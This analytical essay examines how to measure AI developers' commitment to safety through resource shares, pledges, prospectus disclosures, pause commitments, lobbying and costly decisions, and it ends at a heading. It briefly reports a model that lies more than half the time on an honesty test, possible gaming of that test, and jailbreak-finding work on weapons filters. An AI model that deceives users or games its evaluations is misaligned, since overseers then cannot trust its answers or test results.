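Safety's share halves under the narrowest definition and rises by half under the broadest. Both definitions are defensible. Security staff protect the model weights from theft, but they also guard customer records, as they would at any software company. Moderators protect users, but a company needs more of them whenever it gains users, however seriously it takes the dangers of its next model. The company should publish a separate figure for each group so that readers can calculate the share under the definition they prefer.

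The total used to calculate safety's share matters as much. If most of the new employees work in sales, the fall from 10 to 5 percent may reflect only the growth of the sales staff. Suppose the company had 400 researchers at the start, including the 100 in safety, and 600 at the end, including the 150. Safety's share of the research staff was 25 percent both times. This share is more useful for judging whether safety loses out to work on more capable models, because both kinds of work need the same researchers.

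Staff numbers can also make safety's share of the budget look larger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 employees cost $3 billion a year and the company's computing power costs $12 billion. The 150 safety researchers cost $150 million, and they use 2 percent of the computing power, worth $240 million. Safety then gets $390 million out of $15 billion, or 2.6 percent, about half its 5 percent share of the staff.

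AI models are making headcounts even less informative. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors in October 2026 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." A team of 50 with enough chips to run thousands of AI agents might now do more than a team of 150 without them. Computing power is therefore probably the most revealing resource to measure, and it was the subject of the best-known promise of resources for safety.

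### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI said that, over four years, it would devote to this problem 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date." Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

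Several outlets made the pledge sound larger than it was. The South China Morning Post left out "to date," so the 20 percent could seem to include chips OpenAI would acquire later. *AISN 14*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute."

The two missing words limited the pledge to a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would have covered 20,000 of them, or 20 percent. If the company's total then grew to a million chips, those 20,000 would be 2 percent of it, because OpenAI had promised none of the additional 900,000.

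Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing power had grown on that scale, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2 percent of the 2025 figure. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the computing power OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet switched on.

In May 2024, before the team was a year old, both of its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year.

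OpenAI said at the time that it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. That summer Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI told US senators that the pledge had always covered the whole company rather than a single team.

Altman's version was no longer limited to chips secured by 2023, which made the promise bigger. But it also covered safety in general instead of superalignment, which made the promise much easier to keep. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power in a year, including 10 for superalignment research, 60 for training its products to refuse harmful requests, and 130 for software that screens customers' conversations. Superalignment gets 1 percent and safety as a whole gets 20 percent, but the developer would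 need most of that screening anyway to run a chatbot that businesses will buy.

The refusals that Fortune reported did not break the pledge as originally worded, because OpenAI had until July 2027 to keep it, but they were still a bad sign. A company planning to spread a fixed amount of computing power over four years can give less in the first year, but it would normally tell the team so, and it would have little reason to refuse requests far below the total. OpenAI could also argue that its other groups have continued the research, in which case dissolving the team moved the work to other people without reducing it.

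Neither version of the promise came with accounts that outsiders could check, so it is unknown whether OpenAI kept either one. That counts against the company, because its computing power has grown so much that the original pledge now requires only about one chip in fifty, and OpenAI could publish the share without revealing how many chips it has.

### What developers publish

No leading developer has published an audited figure for the share of its staff, money or computing power that goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether that share rose or fell at any of them between 2025 and 2026.

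The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), doesn't measure the share of resources that companies give to safety. Of its 37 indicators, the closest concern the technical safety research a company does and the help it gives to outside researchers. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

The Index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This may be partly because xAI was not among the five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire. But safety researchers usually publish papers or release tools, and it would be unusual for a large team to have done neither.

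Published research is easier to count than chips. On Anthropic's *Research* page, the company lists the number of posts by each of seven teams, 232 in all. Safety's share of them depends on which teams count:

| Teams counted as safety | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | 22% |
| Alignment and interpretability (how models work internally) | 85 | 37% |
| The same, plus the red team that probes models' abilities | 124 | 53% |
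| The same, plus the team that studies effects on society | 154 | 66% |

The other three teams work on economics, engineering and science. A short note counts as much as a year's work, and a post by two teams may appear in both totals.

The more serious problem is that developers keep their most valuable research secret. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 projects to make its models more capable. It publishes 80 of the safety projects, because openness helps the field and the company's reputation, but only 20 of the capability projects, because rivals would copy them. Safety then makes up 80 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research.

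A count of this kind can still show a change within one company if its publishing policy stays the same. If a developer publishes fewer safety papers but as many other papers as before, observers have reason to ask why. The safety researchers may have left, or the company may have started to treat their results as trade secrets.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, dates from October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading.

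But liability doesn't oblige a company to disclose everything of interest. US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not the part that went to safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, lists ten main points from the filing, none of which is a figure for safety. The ten include $141 billion raised from investors, $131 billion still on hand and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power.

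The length of the risk section in a company's prospectus is weak evidence of concern about safety, because companies list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits and writing them down takes little effort. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, puts the filing's risk section at about 30 percent of the text. He also objects that Anthropic presents dangers such as rogue AI agents and lost jobs as possible costs to its shareholders and leaves out much of the harm its products could do to everyone else.

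The filing is more informative about the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to serve the public as well as their owners. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

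Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, but the law does not set how much weight each should get. Suppose a three-month delay would cost Anthropic $5 billion and make a serious accident slightly less likely. The directors could choose the delay, and shareholders would find it harder to object than at an ordinary company. The directors could also decide against the delay and say that they had weighed the public interest. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by the company cannot sue on that basis.

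Anthropic created a trust to strengthen the public side of the balance. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect and remove certain directors, who together make up a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes how the seven seats work:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes |
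| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent |

The seventh director could break a tie, so the trust can be sure of only three votes in a dispute with the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees can't direct everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

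Outsiders who rely on the company's structure are therefore mostly relying on the founders, whose priorities they would have to infer from other evidence. This doesn't show that the founders would choose profit over safety, and they may care about safety more than the trustees do.

Mowshowitz finds that, where safety and profit conflict, the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, and a promise to sacrifice revenue would put off some buyers. A company therefore has a reason to understate its commitment to safety to investors and to overstate it to regulators. The filing is still useful as a record of the minimum Anthropic led investors to expect, which it will have exceeded if it later gives up revenue for safety.

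Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published eight days before the filing, commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may, but need not, add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this one can grow with the company.

The 5 percent should not count as safety spending, because Anthropic's examples of what the fund might do are large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers displaced by AI. The company will also own the fund outright, so it will control the shares until the fund gives them away.

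Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the public. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. The foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) does cite results, including more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found in widely used software with Claude's help. Most of its examples, however, are of customers doing good things with Claude. These are evidence that the product is useful, but they don't measure how much Anthropic spends on making it safe.

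### Safety work that also sells the product

Much safety work would make sense for a company that cared only about money. Banks and hospitals won't buy a model that strangers can easily trick into revealing confidential records, so a developer that prevents this may just be doing what its customers pay for. Anthropic says its research on safety and interpretability has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit, and gives this as the reason for keeping the work inside the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the company's founders believe safety and commercial success are closely linked.

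If they are right, even a large safety budget is weak evidence of the company's priorities. The work may protect the public just as well, but it doesn't show what the company would do if safety stopped being profitable. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay quotes, makes the same point about Anthropic's public mission, saying that the real test will come when the mission "becomes costly."

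An observer can estimate a developer's unusual commitment to safety by subtracting what a purely commercial company would have spent from what the developer spent. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on safety, and rivals of similar size that make no special claims about safety spend about $250 million on reliability, filters and security. Only the remaining $150 million is evidence of unusual commitment. The estimate will be rough, since the rivals may care about safety too without advertising it.

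An observer can also look separately at safety work that few customers would pay for, such as research on whether future models might hide their objectives, grants to independent researchers, and safety tools that the developer gives to its competitors. Some of this work brings good publicity or helps with recruiting, so it is an imperfect measure of how much a company prioritizes safety. But if a company cuts this work first when money is short and keeps the filters its customers want, that shows a priority that its total safety spending would not. Giving up revenue for safety, for example by delaying a release, is stronger evidence of commitment than any budget line.

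### Cheap measures that protect more

Spending is a poor guide to protection when a cheap measure works better than an expensive one. A developer might spend $2 million removing the most dangerous biology papers from its training data, while a rival spends $50 million on filters that are less reliable at keeping its model from sharing the same information. A ranking by spending would put the rival first, and rewarding companies for their safety budgets could encourage waste.

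This objection is decisive against using resource shares to judge how safe a company's models are. It is weaker against using them to judge how much priority the company gives safety, since assigning its best researchers to safety shows that it cares, even if their first ideas fail. Still, a company that truly wants protection will also look for measures that need few resources, so an observer should consider each spending figure alongside a result that the company promised in advance.

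A goal from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows what such a result might look like. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find as many serious jailbreaks of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons as all those outsiders combined. It gave itself until January 1, 2027, and said it had only moderate confidence of success. It reported reaching the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with rewards programs that had run from April to September.

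The goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, and Anthropic could have failed to reach it. If the company succeeded with five people, it deserves more credit than one that failed with fifty. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success. An outside examiner would want to see the jailbreaks each side found and how the company decided which were serious. The rewards programs Anthropic used for the comparison targeted its biological weapons filters, so the examiner should also ask how well the system does on chemical weapons.

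### Relabeling

Once outsiders judge companies by the share of resources they give to safety, companies will have a reason to label more of their work as safety. A company might move an engineer who makes a model follow instructions better to its "alignment" team without changing the engineer's work. This would raise the company's safety share without making anyone safer. OpenAI's move from superalignment to safety across the company similarly allowed more work to count toward its 20 percent computing pledge, whether or not the company intended that.

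Some reclassification of work as safety work is legitimate. In aviation and nuclear power, people whose job titles don't mention safety do much of the safety work. Similarly, an AI developer that builds safety into every team may do better than one that confines it to a single department. Counting only the resources of a dedicated safety department would understate the first developer's effort.

Safety work should be defined before anyone collects the numbers, and an independent auditor should check how the company applies the definition. The definition should be based on hours worked and chips used rather than job titles, so that an engineer who spends a fifth of the week on dangerous-capability tests counts as a fifth of a full-time safety employee. It should also state how to treat borderline work such as security and moderation. If the company changes the definition, it should recalculate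 the figures for earlier years, just as companies restate old accounts after a change in accounting method.

The auditor can check a random sample instead of every record. Suppose the company with 3,000 employees reports 150 full-time safety researchers, and the auditor reads the project records of 50 of them and finds that 35 meet the definition. If the same proportion holds for all 150, about 105 people meet it, and safety's share of staff falls from 5 to 3.5 percent. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 4 percent.

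Computing power is easier to audit because developers already log which team runs each job and on which chips. An auditor could divide the chip-hours used for safety research over a year by those used for all research, then publish only safety's average share and its share of the capacity added that year. These percentages wouldn't reveal to rivals how many chips the company owns. The auditor should also record how many chip-hours the safety teams requested. If a team received 3 percent, it matters whether it asked for 3 percent or 15, because the size of the refusals is better evidence of the company's priorities than the 3 percent alone.

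## Reading decisions in which safety had a price

Decisions that force a company to choose between safety and something else it wants, such as revenue or an earlier release, reveal more about its priorities than its budgets or pledges do. A pledge is easy to publish, so a company may publish one whether or not it cares about safety. Few companies would turn down a large contract or hold back a finished model unless they valued what they got in return. Economists call such an act a costly signal because the sacrifice would deter an organization that was indifferent to safety.

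### Putting bounds on what safety is worth to a company

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $50 million a week, but delays its release by four weeks to finish the safety tests. It values the safety gained at no less than the $200 million it gives up. Suppose it later refuses a delay that would cost $1 billion. If that delay offered about the same safety and the company's circumstances hadn't changed, the company values that safety at between $200 million and $1 billion.

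An observer can work out such bounds in four steps:

1. Identify the options the company had, including any it never announced. A company that refused a four-week delay but released its model to only 200 trusted customers did not simply choose speed.
2. Estimate what each option would have cost, using what the company knew at the time. A contract that later proved worthless was still a sacrifice if managers expected it to bring in $100 million.
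3. Check that the company was free to choose. A law, a court order or a shortage of chips can settle the matter for it.
4. Ask what the company would have done anyway. If its engineers needed two of the four weeks to repair the billing software, only the other two count as a price paid for safety, and the minimum falls to $100 million.

Estimating the cost is usually the hardest step. The revenue missed during a delay can overstate it, because some customers wait and buy later. If 60 percent of the missed sales in the example arrive later, the four-week delay costs $80 million instead of $200 million. But a delay can cost more than the revenue missed during it if customers sign yearlong contracts with a rival in the meantime.

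Outsiders will therefore have a range of estimates, and should use the low end for a cost the company accepted and the high end for a cost it refused. Suppose the accepted delay cost between $80 million and $250 million, and the refused one would have cost between $700 million and $1.4 billion. The cautious conclusion is that the company values the safety gained at somewhere between $80 million and $1.4 billion. That range is wide, but it rules out the claims that the company places no value on safety and that it would pay any price for it.

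Sometimes the bounds contradict each other. If a company paid $200 million for one safety improvement and then refused to pay $50 million for a similar one, an estimate may be wrong, the earlier decision may have had a hidden benefit, or the company's priorities may have changed. Investigators can use such contradictions to choose which decisions to examine.

### Anthropic's Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded unrestricted use of the company's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

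Anthropic could legally have accepted the terms. The contract's maximum value overstates the direct loss from refusing, since the government might never have spent the full amount and Anthropic would have kept only part of it as profit. But Anthropic also knew when it decided that the Pentagon had threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would have endangered its sales to other defense contractors. An observer should include that risk in the expected loss, then subtract whatever Anthropic expected to gain in public goodwill or by keeping employees who might have resigned over the contract.

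The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would accept substantial losses to keep its models out of two uses, but much weaker evidence about how it supervises the military uses it permits. When journalists later asked Dario Amodei, its chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

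### Restricting Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks on such flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and restricted access. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

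The restriction cost Anthropic money only if it could have sold more than it did. Suppose a general release would have brought in $300 million a month and the restricted one brought in $100 million. Two months of restriction would then have cost $400 million. But if Anthropic had only enough chips to support $150 million in sales a month, the restriction would have cost $100 million, and the other $300 million would have been lost to the chip shortage. Anthropic's records of unused computing power during those months would show which case is closer to the truth.

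A company that cared only about money might also have held Mythos back. Criminals with cheap access to such a model could have done visible damage that victims would trace to Anthropic, and the lawsuits might have cost more than the sales brought in. Anthropic's explanation may still be true, but this possible financial motive makes the decision weaker evidence of an unusual concern for safety.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

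The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and said it did so to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the improvement from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

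The financial cost is harder to estimate. Few customers buy a model to attack computers, but security firms use the same skills to find flaws in their clients' systems. If the removal had also made Kimi worse at ordinary programming, Moonshot would have sacrificed far more, so an observer should compare the two versions' programming scores as well.

Moonshot could have protected against misuse more fully by keeping the model's weights private. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates their publication to November 4. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. But withholding the weights would have meant abandoning the open releases on which the company built its reputation. Moonshot was willing to give up some capability for safety, but not its open releases. A hacking score of 81 percent is a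 poor result for anyone worried about misuse, but there is still evidence that Moonshot deliberately made its model less capable.

### Missing tests and disputed thresholds

In February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. The upgraded mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she reported finding no published evaluations of the upgrade.

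A Google spokesperson first told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

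If Google had done the tests, it would have given up very little by publishing the results on time, unless a report would have revealed an unannounced model a week early. Publishing late would then mean that Google put a low value on telling the public promptly. If it had not done the tests, it refused to delay one product by perhaps a week, which would be much more damaging. Dated test records would show whether it had done them.

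xAI's case is harder to excuse. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the model was for programming, so the threshold didn't apply. It could have written that exception into the rule a week earlier at no cost, when it probably knew that the model was about to launch. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's computer than in one that only talks. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI may have improved the model until it passed, which is how a threshold should work, or it may have found a favorable way to run the test.

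OpenAI's dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026 and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Under its reading, OpenAI could therefore postpone the safeguards indefinitely without appearing to refuse them.

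### Acts that a government compels

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Losing the models for nineteen days may have cost Anthropic more than many voluntary delays would, but the withdrawal isn't evidence of how much the company would give up for safety, because it had no lawful alternative.

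OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, since the government requested it rather than ordering it. But the government had just shown what it could do to a developer, and OpenAI may have doubted that it could safely refuse. In both cases, what the company did beyond what the government ordered or requested is better evidence of its commitment to safety. For example, if Anthropic had kept extra restrictions on its models after July 1, it would have been accepting their disadvantages by choice.

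### Anthropic's pause commitment before and after

A developer that makes a pause commitment agrees to stop work if safety requires it, before knowing how much it would lose by stopping. Anthropic published the best-known pause commitment in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered both developing and deploying models.

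The third version took effect on February 24, 2026, in the same month as the dispute with the Pentagon. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay in certain situations:

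| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
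| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Many people would most want someone to slow down if even one careless competitor were close behind Anthropic. Neither promise to delay would apply then, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe.

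The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it could still pause whenever it thought best. But it had always had that freedom, and the old commitment was valuable because it made pausing an obligation.

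Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it hoped. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to build, since researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible." Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

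Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. If he is right that the pressure was harmful, Anthropic should now be franker about danger in its reports, and readers can check whether it is.

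The old policy did change what Anthropic did while compliance was affordable. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards for its newest models, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it described as a reasonable cost. It did so although it wasn't certain that the models had crossed the threshold. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard those models had to meet by widening the group of insiders whose attacks the standard excluded. Anthropic later removed the obligation to pause, before compliance could become very expensive. It acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while reckless competitors went ahead.

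Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before having to keep it, rather than breaking it by training a model it had promised not to train. If Anthropic saw a 20 percent chance that the old policy would force it into an unwanted pause costing $30 billion, keeping the promise had an expected cost of $6 billion. Dropping it would then imply that Anthropic valued the promise's benefits, including public trust, at less than $6 billion, but not that it would refuse any particular pause. And if pausing alone would make the world less safe, Anthropic gave up no safety by dropping the promise. The new policy is consistent with that argument against pausing alone, because Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, though Anthropic alone decides when it is.

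### Changes at other developers

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The companies' own documents support the charge to different degrees:

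| Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No exception for what rivals do | May adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols (version 1.0) | The response "may involve" a hold (version 2.0); may judge a release partly by what other public models can already do (version 3.1, April 2026) |
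| Meta | "Stop development" at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk (February 2025) | "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level (version 2) |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to the exception. The company would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective." Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the exception. The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the total.

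Google reasons the same way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, and argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. But the case that Google DeepMind abandoned a firm pledge is weaker than the case against Anthropic. Google DeepMind's original framework allowed it to add "additional protocols," such as more precise tests, instead of imposing a hold, so it had never promised a hold. The next version listed a hold as only one possible response.

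Meta's change is the most mixed. Meta (2025) had promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company couldn't reduce the danger. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* extends the critical level to models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. This is a lower threshold, and the framework adds loss of human control to the dangers considered, so more models may now reach the critical level. Meta still promises to continue development only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

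If every developer's safeguards depend on those of its rivals, each can weaken its own once another has done so. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think this encourages a race to the bottom, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board."

### "Not a safe AI company"

Reactions to Anthropic's new policy were harsh. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted developers' safety commitments at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current models. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies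 once they became inconvenient.

The most prominent attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges," and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation." They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

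The evidence supports some of the accusations better than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it published a long explanation and keeps the old versions online, so it hardly did this quietly. It also warns of catastrophic risks while building increasingly powerful models, as alleged, but it defends this openly by arguing that a careful developer must stay at the front to influence the others. The statement also lacks a standard for "safe." Probably no leading developer qualifies if the word means that a company's work poses no serious risk of catastrophe. It could instead mean safer than rivals, but the statement doesn't compare Anthropic with them.

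The variety of signatories is somewhat informative. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include Nobel and Turing Award winners and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, also signed. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its image while disagreeing about what it should do instead. Some may have commercial motives, since a co-founder of xAI and one of Hugging Face signed too. A physicist's Nobel Prize is not evidence about Anthropic's safety procedures, and most of the signatories gave up nothing by signing.

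### Lobbying and political spending

A company can ask for regulation in public and lobby against it in a legislature, where fewer people are watching. *Artificial Guarantees*, an undated list by the campaign group ControlAI, compares executives' statements with their companies' lobbying. It contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing and auditing with its lobbying against testing and auditing rules in California, and OpenAI's professed belief in regulation with its lobbying to reduce EU rules.

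The California entry concerns SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic wanted the state to penalize companies after a disaster rather than enforce precautions beforehand. Legislators amended the bill, and in August 2024 Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it anyway. ControlAI's list omits this change of position, which matters because a company that only wanted to block the bill would have had little reason to support it after winning its amendments. But the amendments also weakened the bill, so Anthropic gave up less by supporting it than it would have by supporting the original.

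When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it had already had a published safety framework for two years, so complying would take less work for it than for a developer starting from nothing. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty. The endorsement is evidence that Anthropic supports some regulation, but only weak evidence that it would support rules that forced it to change its plans.

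A company that cares about safety may still oppose a safety bill because it is badly drafted, duplicates other rules, or imposes costs that small competitors can't bear. The amendments the company requests are more informative, because some make a law easier to obey, such as defining a vague term, while others remove a duty, such as deleting outside audits. It also matters whether the company supports an equally demanding alternative. Many developers say they prefer one national law to fifty state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A company that backed that plan could not claim that it opposed state rules only to get stronger national ones.

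Spending lets us estimate some of these preferences in dollars. If a company spends $10 million on a campaign that it expects to lower a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it must value the bill's defeat at $100 million or more. If complying would cost only $5 million a year, the company probably fears something else in the bill, such as lawsuits or delayed launches.

Public filings contain only part of the information needed for such a calculation. In federal lobbying reports, a company lists the bills it lobbied on and its total spending for the quarter, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each bill. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors, but political nonprofits often don't have to. Observers therefore need to combine the filings with companies' letters to legislators and the text of the amendments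 those companies propose.

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman contributed his own money, so his contribution is better evidence of what he wants than of what OpenAI wants.

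In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The money came from the company itself, which implies that it valued the expected result at $20 million or more. That result might include safer AI, rules that burden its competitors more than itself, and a better reputation, and the payment alone doesn't show how much each mattered to the company. The sum was also small for a company that raised more than $81 billion from investors nine months later. Supporting a bill that would delay Anthropic's own next model would be far stronger evidence of commitment to safety, particularly if the bill didn't delay its competitors.

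## Using incidents, staff testimony and outside tests

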